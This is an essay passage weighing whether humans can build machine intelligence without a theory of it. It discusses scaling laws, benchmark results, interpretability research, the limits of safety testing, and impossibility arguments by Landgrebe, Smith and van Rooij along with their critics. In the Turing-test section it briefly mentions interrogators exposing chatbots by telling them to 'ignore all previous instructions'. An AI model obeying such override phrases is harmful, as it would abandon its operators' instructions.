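Builders also have scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, the amount of data and the amount of computing. Suppose the error is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05, an invented but plausible exponent. Ten times as much computing then multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. These laws are so regular that a company can measure the trend on small models and predict the error of a model that will cost far more to train. Similar theory helps builders choose a large model's learning rate by experimenting on small ones.

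This is useful, but it isn't a theory of intelligence. Simon and colleagues say that we still don't know why the error follows such a law or what determines the exponent. The law also doesn't directly predict abilities, so an engineer may know that the next model's error will be 11 per cent lower without knowing whether it can prove a certain kind of theorem. They also write that there is no unified scientific account of why or how neural networks do what they do, and that engineers found most training methods by trial and error.

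If training a large enough network on enough data does produce machine intelligence, the argument that human limits stop us fails whether or not that recipe counts as a theory of intelligence. If it counts, people have already discovered the theory, so it can't be beyond them. If it doesn't, they have been building without a theory.

### What the trained systems can do

The change has been most dramatic in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, after Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections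 could account for at most a small part of the rise.

Mathematics is arguably a narrow skill with a lot of written material to learn from. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid this by using small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, it tests whether AI agents can adapt to unfamiliar environments. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.50 per cent in March 2026, by ARC Prize's later count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000.

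That score is for ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features.

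It isn't obvious which of these measures is better. OpenAI had already made its case for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness. Once Sol could keep its earlier reasoning, and condense it when it grew too long, it solved all six levels. Letting a model keep its reasoning is reasonable, since a person who kept forgetting her own would play badly too. But ARC Prize needs a setup that treats every company's models alike. The higher score is as relevant as the lower one to what people can build, because people also built the harness without a theory of intelligence.

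Newer results have followed the September scores. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on a widely used index of general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and continued to use mostly an older model from another company.

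### Whether this is general intelligence

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), even with a score of 99.9 per cent. It counts efficiency as part of intelligence, so in its view a system that needs far more resources than a person to solve a puzzle is less intelligent than its score suggests. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, denied that Astra was AGI.

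Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, goes further. He thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence at all, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Even if he is right, this doesn't help the argument from closure much. LeCun wants to train networks that predict how the world will change, instead of networks that predict text. He disagrees with OpenAI about what to train, but he too expects the system to learn most of what it knows. (Landgrebe and Smith's objection, that nobody has the mathematics for any of these routes, is a different one.)

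No system can clearly do the full range of human intellectual work yet, so training hasn't strictly refuted the claim that builders need a theory. The remaining abilities may be the ones that require one. But the claim is already much weaker than it was. In 2000 Fodor thought nobody could simulate common sense without a new idea about abduction, and machines now do some abduction although nobody has found that idea. Anyone who says the same of the remaining abilities should explain, before a machine acquires them, what makes them different.

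### What the builders can't explain

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers don't understand how their own systems work, and that this concern is justified. He thought this lack of understanding was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Newcomen knew what each part of his steam engine was for, even though he didn't know thermodynamics.

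Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to change this by analyzing the inner workings of trained networks. One of their most complete results is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 54, an eight-letter word won't fit. The model doesn't receive text as individual characters, so it has to keep count in some other way. They found that it represents the count as a position along a curve in a high-dimensional space, and that parts of the network in effect rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width. They could also disrupt the counting with certain misleading characters, which is good evidence that they had found the real mechanism.

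Training produced that mechanism without anyone designing it, and people later figured out how it works, so humans can understand at least some of what goes on inside these systems. But breaking lines is a very small part of what a language model does.

Larger tasks are much harder to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, gives two reasons. Researchers may find a part of the network that retrieves facts about Paris, for example, without knowing whether other parts do the same job. And most methods for tracing a calculation explain how the model chose a single word or part of a word, while a long proof contains thousands of such choices, each depending on those before it. The review also warns that a change that steers one model's behaviour may not work on another.

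It is also hard to know when an explanation is right. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the results. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the two fields in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They think that as the tools for looking inside networks improve, the difficulty is shifting to working out what the observations prove. They also say that researchers need evidence from outside a model to show that its mechanisms reveal anything about the rest of the world. So even a full account of one language model might be a theory only of that model, and not of intelligence.

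### Whether a theory is attainable

Simon and colleagues expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would explain neural networks roughly as physics explains gases. One reason for their optimism is that engineers can record every weight and every update during training, so they see the obstacle as complexity.

Simon and colleagues also point to regularities that seem to need a simple explanation. Networks with different designs, trained on different data, often come to represent things in similar ways, and the similarity tends to grow as they get better. If that holds up, intelligence may rest on general principles rather than a collection of unrelated tricks. But the evidence is disputed, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

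Others doubt that there is a theory to find. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that a network's calculations have no short description, or none that a human could follow. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a stronger claim by comparing language models with expert systems, which are programs made of rules that people wrote by hand. It argues, roughly, that if we could write down everything a language model does as a set of rules, an expert system could have done it too, but the valuable abilities are those that expert systems never had.

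The same paper cites a result called the Complexity Gap Theorem, according to which any explanation much simpler than a model must get some cases wrong. A list of a thousand random digits illustrates why something like this should be true. If a much shorter rule could reproduce the whole list, the list wouldn't be random.

These arguments are about explaining everything a trained model does. A theory of intelligence only has to be detailed enough to design a system from, so it can predict many of the system's individual answers wrongly or not at all. The weights of a large model would fill many thousands of books, while the rule for updating them fits on one line, so it is at least possible that the important principles are closer in length to the rule than to the weights.

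Still, the theory that Simon and colleagues describe might leave out what we most want to know. It deals mainly with coarse quantities, such as the average error. They say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they hope interpretability research will supply the rest. They admit that extending it to large language models will be hard. Somebody who thinks humans can't understand a theory of intelligence could accept every result in their paper and still think the hard part is to come.

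That may be true, but it is weak evidence for closure. Researchers have had systems like these to study for only a few years, and Simon and colleagues note that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. A theory within our reach could easily still be missing.

### Building without assurance

If the theory did turn out to be beyond human understanding, people could go on building intelligent machines, but they might never be able to predict what a new one could do before they tried it. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute is a mild example. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol and could inspect every number inside it, but was puzzled by the model's low scores and had to experiment with the settings to find out that it could do much better.

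Safety is a more serious case. Without a theory, engineers have to rely largely on tests, and a system can pass many tests and still make dangerous mistakes. Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous mistake. If its rate of dangerous mistakes were 0.3 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the engineers can rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent. If people use the system a billion times, a rate of 0.3 per cent means three million dangerous mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system, which nobody can guarantee for one that can do almost anything.

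More tests would lower the figure, and interpretability researchers may find some dangers that tests miss. Engineers who understood why a system behaves as it does could do better, much as someone who understands the forces in a bridge doesn't have to test it with every possible combination of lorries. Charlesworth's theorem suggests that even then they couldn't prove some things about a system as capable as themselves. But without any theory, they could remain permanently in Turing's position, teaching increasingly clever machines without quite knowing what is going on inside them.

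## The claim that the mathematics for any route is missing

Builders who take an indirect route to machine intelligence don't need a theory of intelligence, but they may still need mathematics that nobody has. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue that designing or training an intelligent machine requires a mathematical model, and that no existing mathematics can provide an adequate one. They think evolving a machine would face the same problem. They also make this case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

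Landgrebe and Smith use "model" to mean something much less demanding than a theory of intelligence. Some people object that engineers often work by trial and error, without any model. Landgrebe and Smith answer that if a device works, someone can build a model of how it works. They also count a trained neural network as a mathematical model because it is an algorithm, even if it has 175 billion parameters like OpenAI's GPT-3 and nobody understands it. They argue that no network, understood or not, could fit the world well enough.

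Landgrebe and Smith borrow their standard of intelligence from Brooks, the roboticist who wondered if people are smart enough to build things like themselves. In 1991 he described his goal as robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce. An ant can do this, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that we can't build a machine that does, and conclude that human-level intelligence is out of reach too.

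That conclusion follows only if intellectual work depends on the abilities that ants have. Current AI systems can prove theorems even though they couldn't survive in a garden as an ant can. Still, Landgrebe and Smith's reasons for thinking that we can't build an ant would also apply to other machines, such as those that have to talk to people or drive cars.

### Three properties of complex systems

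Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems, such as animals, conversations and the weather, differ in three ways from what they call logic systems, such as steam engines.

The first is that their variables change. A few facts, such as where the pieces are and whose turn it is, completely describe a game of chess. But if the players are children who get bored and use the pieces as soldiers in a story, those facts leave out things that now matter, such as which bishop is the wounded general. The system's phase space, the space of all its possible states, has changed. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples include a child who learns to swim.

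Complex systems are also non-ergodic. Roughly, a system is ergodic if watching one member for a long time gives the same averages as watching many members at once. Dice are ergodic, because rolling one die 6,000 times produces about as many sixes as rolling 6,000 dice once.

Suppose that many gamblers start with $100 each and repeatedly toss a coin. Heads increases a gambler's money by 50 per cent, and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. The expected gain is 5 per cent a toss, so after 20 tosses the expected average across the gamblers is about $265. But one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, so a gambler who gets ten of each ends up with about $35. The average across the gamblers is therefore a poor guide to what happens to a typical gambler over time. Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim that nobody can deduce laws from observing non-ergodic systems. Their example is a group of children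 in a playground, whose patterns of play may change at any moment.

Finally, complex systems depend on their context. The solar system would work the same way if it were a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri, but a housefly behaves erratically when it gets caught behind a window pane.

These properties cause trouble for any model. If the variables change, a model defined in terms of the old ones becomes inaccurate. If the past doesn't represent the future, a network trained on past examples will learn patterns that no longer hold. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a self-driving car that meets a flock of birds flying low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, a situation that may resemble nothing in the car's training data.

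All this makes modelling harder but doesn't show that it is impossible. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet its rule can be stated in one sentence. Someone with only one gambler's records could discover the rule by dividing each amount by the one before, which always gives 1.5 or 0.6. New variables don't necessarily make modelling impossible either. The English alphabet has had the same 26 letters for centuries, but people use it to describe things that nobody had thought of when they learned to write. A language model also works with a fixed set of symbols, and someone can use those symbols to tell it that the bishop is now a general.

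### A limit of present knowledge

Landgrebe and Smith reject Chalmers's argument from evolution. They say that we don't know how to engineer the drive to survive and reproduce that all living things have, and can't model evolutionary pressure outside highly artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They add that if we knew how to emulate evolution, we wouldn't need to, because intelligent life is less complex than the process that produced it and would be easier to emulate directly.

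But starting a process doesn't require a model of it. Anyone with a match can start a forest fire, although nobody can predict the path of every flame. Someone who wanted to evolve an intelligent machine could likewise try different starting conditions without being able to predict the results.

Landgrebe and Smith also concede that their conclusion holds for the mathematics that exists today, and that adequate methods may appear in future, though only if mathematics and physics are fundamentally transformed. To establish cognitive closure, and not just a contingent limit, they would have to show that no human could ever form the ideas of the new mathematics.

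The book is less willing to concede this. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they say the discovery needed for human-level AI would be a kind of revolution that leaders in the field have ruled out, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

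William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, thinks this confuses the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that there can't be one. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it with evidence for the first. They say they mean impossibility in the mathematical sense, and their example is Turing's proof that no program can settle every halting problem. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof.

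Appealing to Feynman and Heisenberg doesn't prove that the mathematics is missing. As Rapaport says, our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also found that the complex-systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on disagrees with them. The textbook describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the claim that nobody will ever understand them.

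### Whether the model has to be exact

Rapaport's other objection is that builders may not need an exact model. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that a self-driving car needs the sort of reliability a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have that. Rapaport suggests comparing the total number of serious accidents that self-driving cars and human drivers have. By that measure, a car could be good enough even if it sometimes had accidents of a kind that people never have.

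The same goes for the brain. Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, and that this requires a model that predicts the brain's behaviour. Rapaport distinguishes emulating something, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which can mean only getting the same results. Two programs can sort a list of names by completely different methods and produce the same list. People also vary a great deal in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall within the human range, not match any particular person's brain.

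An exact model might even be a hindrance. Rapaport cites the physicist Frank Wilczek's example that a description of every atom of gas in a hot-air balloon would only distract the pilot. People deal with a complex world using incomplete models, though they often make mistakes. If incomplete models are good enough for people, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a machine would need a perfect one.

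This seems to me a better objection than the one about future mathematics, because it doesn't depend on a discovery that may never be made. But it doesn't show that the models we have are good enough. Rapaport himself doubted in 2023 that statistical learning alone would be sufficient, and thought that ChatGPT only appeared to understand what it said.

### Conversation as a test

In a 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith claimed that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations through machine learning, because recorded conversations are never representative of future ones. They made the testable prediction that a trained model would fail in some conversation before long, perhaps the very next one, and in a way that showed it couldn't meet basic human expectations.

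Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave several systems the test that Turing proposed. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from the research recruitment website Prolific. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

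If interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the human, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. Some language models had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. The test also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak chatbot.

| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the person |
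|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the 19-year-old | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the 19-year-old | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the role | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the role | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in its role significantly more often than they chose the real person. But the median game had only eight messages, and very short answers give a machine few opportunities to make a mistake. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or used a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen say the test measures how humanlike a machine is and does not directly test intelligence.

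Other researchers have had mixed results. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the language model. The paper calls claims that language models have passed the test premature. Jones and Bergen list this experiment among those that used older models, so the result may reflect the model as much as the rules. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version in which judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With only 36 games, they could easily have missed a moderate ability among the judges to spot the machine.

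None of this strictly refutes Landgrebe and Smith. They meant spontaneous conversation over a longer period, and said that people's willingness to chat with a bot for entertainment was a different matter. But it is almost impossible to refute a prediction that a machine will eventually fail in some conversation, because people fail in conversations too. A fair test has to compare machines with people, and in Jones and Bergen's study real people did worse than GPT-4.5 when it played its role.

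The evidence against their reason for the prediction is stronger than the evidence against the prediction itself. If recorded conversations were useless as a guide to new ones, a trained model should do badly even in a short chat with a stranger. But the model did adequately in short chats that were new to it.

Landgrebe and Smith knew about language models in 2021. They wrote that these systems do not generalise, despite recent progress, and would always be restricted to narrow tasks, even if engineers could easily adapt them to new ones. They expected the mismatch between training data and reality to become more obvious as the range of tasks grew. In the book, they said that no one could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Since then the range of tasks has grown enormously, and the same general kind of system now chats,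 diagnoses illnesses and proves theorems. These systems still make strange mistakes, but widening the range has not had the effect that Landgrebe and Smith expected.

### A proof about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what Rapaport found missing from Landgrebe and Smith's book, a mathematical proof. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that a program that behaves like a person could exist. They claim to prove that finding one by learning from data is intractable.

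They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. Her examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that meets this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by choosing a behaviour at random. The program has to beat chance by a small margin, ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the description of the situation.

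Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark, and a person might give any of 10. A program that chose at random would be right 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*, Dr. Ingenia's program has to be right only 2 per cent of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as her chance of finding one doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows.

A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too quickly with its size, *n*. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and as slow if it grows like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 300, *n*³ is 27 million, but 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

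Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that NP-hardness became accepted as a sign of intractability because many problems that people already believed to be intractable "in the general case" turned out to be NP-hard.

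The hard part is finding the program, since running it could be quick. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that cognitive scientists generally assume people think with limited resources and in a realistic amount of time.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers and have to decide whether a short, fast program can predict every answer or no program that short can do noticeably better than guessing. You know that one of the two is true. A good cipher shows why telling them apart might be hard. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, although a short program that contains the key can produce it. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

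Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any source of data. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. She gives the method some of the questions and answers, and it produces a program.
2. She tests the program on new questions.
3. She repeats this enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, the answers are predictable. Otherwise they are not.

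That would be a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys", and say that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike isn't testing it critically enough.

### Which data the proof covers

The proof depends on the learning method working on any source of data, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this is its mistake. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, one symbol stands for the situations people meet and what they do in them, but in the proof the same symbol stands for almost any source of data. A method that learns well from human behaviour might be useless on ciphers, in which case it couldn't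 solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out things machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so we could replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories. The same argument would then prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even prove that no machine can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

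The mistake is to assume that a problem must be hard because it belongs to a class that is hard in general. Suppose you are planning a party with conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Carl or Dina must stay away". Deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions is NP-hard if each can mention three people, but easy if each mentions at most two. Guerzhoy makes this point with the logical problems on which this example is based.

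The proof does restrict the data slightly, to sources from which a computer could quickly generate examples. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows ciphers and much other behaviour that no human would produce. He also rejects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than a real engineer's. Her perfect data made it easier, but having to cope with any source of data may have made it harder.

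One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can use ciphers with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes some data that is hard to learn from. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become easier if the training data include the person's working or a computer program for the cipher. In any case, people can't learn a good cipher just by looking at coded messages, so a machine wouldn't need to do this to be as intelligent as a person.

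A proof about human behaviour would also have to account for inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learner prefer some patterns to others. Some image-recognition networks look for the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, summarises the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and a useful bias is an assumption of that kind. Guerzhoy admits that we may never discover the right biases for human-level AI. A defender of closure might cite this, but engineers could also come across them by trial and error.

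Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown it to be inevitable. But they also claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance, which is hard to believe. If a chatbot picked its replies at random from all possible strings of 100 characters, nearly all of them would be gibberish. Any system that usually answers in relevant English sentences does vastly better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But NP-hardness describes how fast the difficulty grows, and doesn't establish whether the situations people face are already too complex.

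Even a repaired proof would leave other routes open. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers any means of producing the AI, but in the formal problem Dr. Ingenia starts with only examples of behaviour and a limit on the program's length. Someone who copied a brain would also have measurements of what goes on inside it, and someone with a theory of intelligence might be able to write the program without learning it from examples. A repaired proof would therefore give builders a stronger reason to want a theory, but it wouldn't be evidence that humans can't find one.
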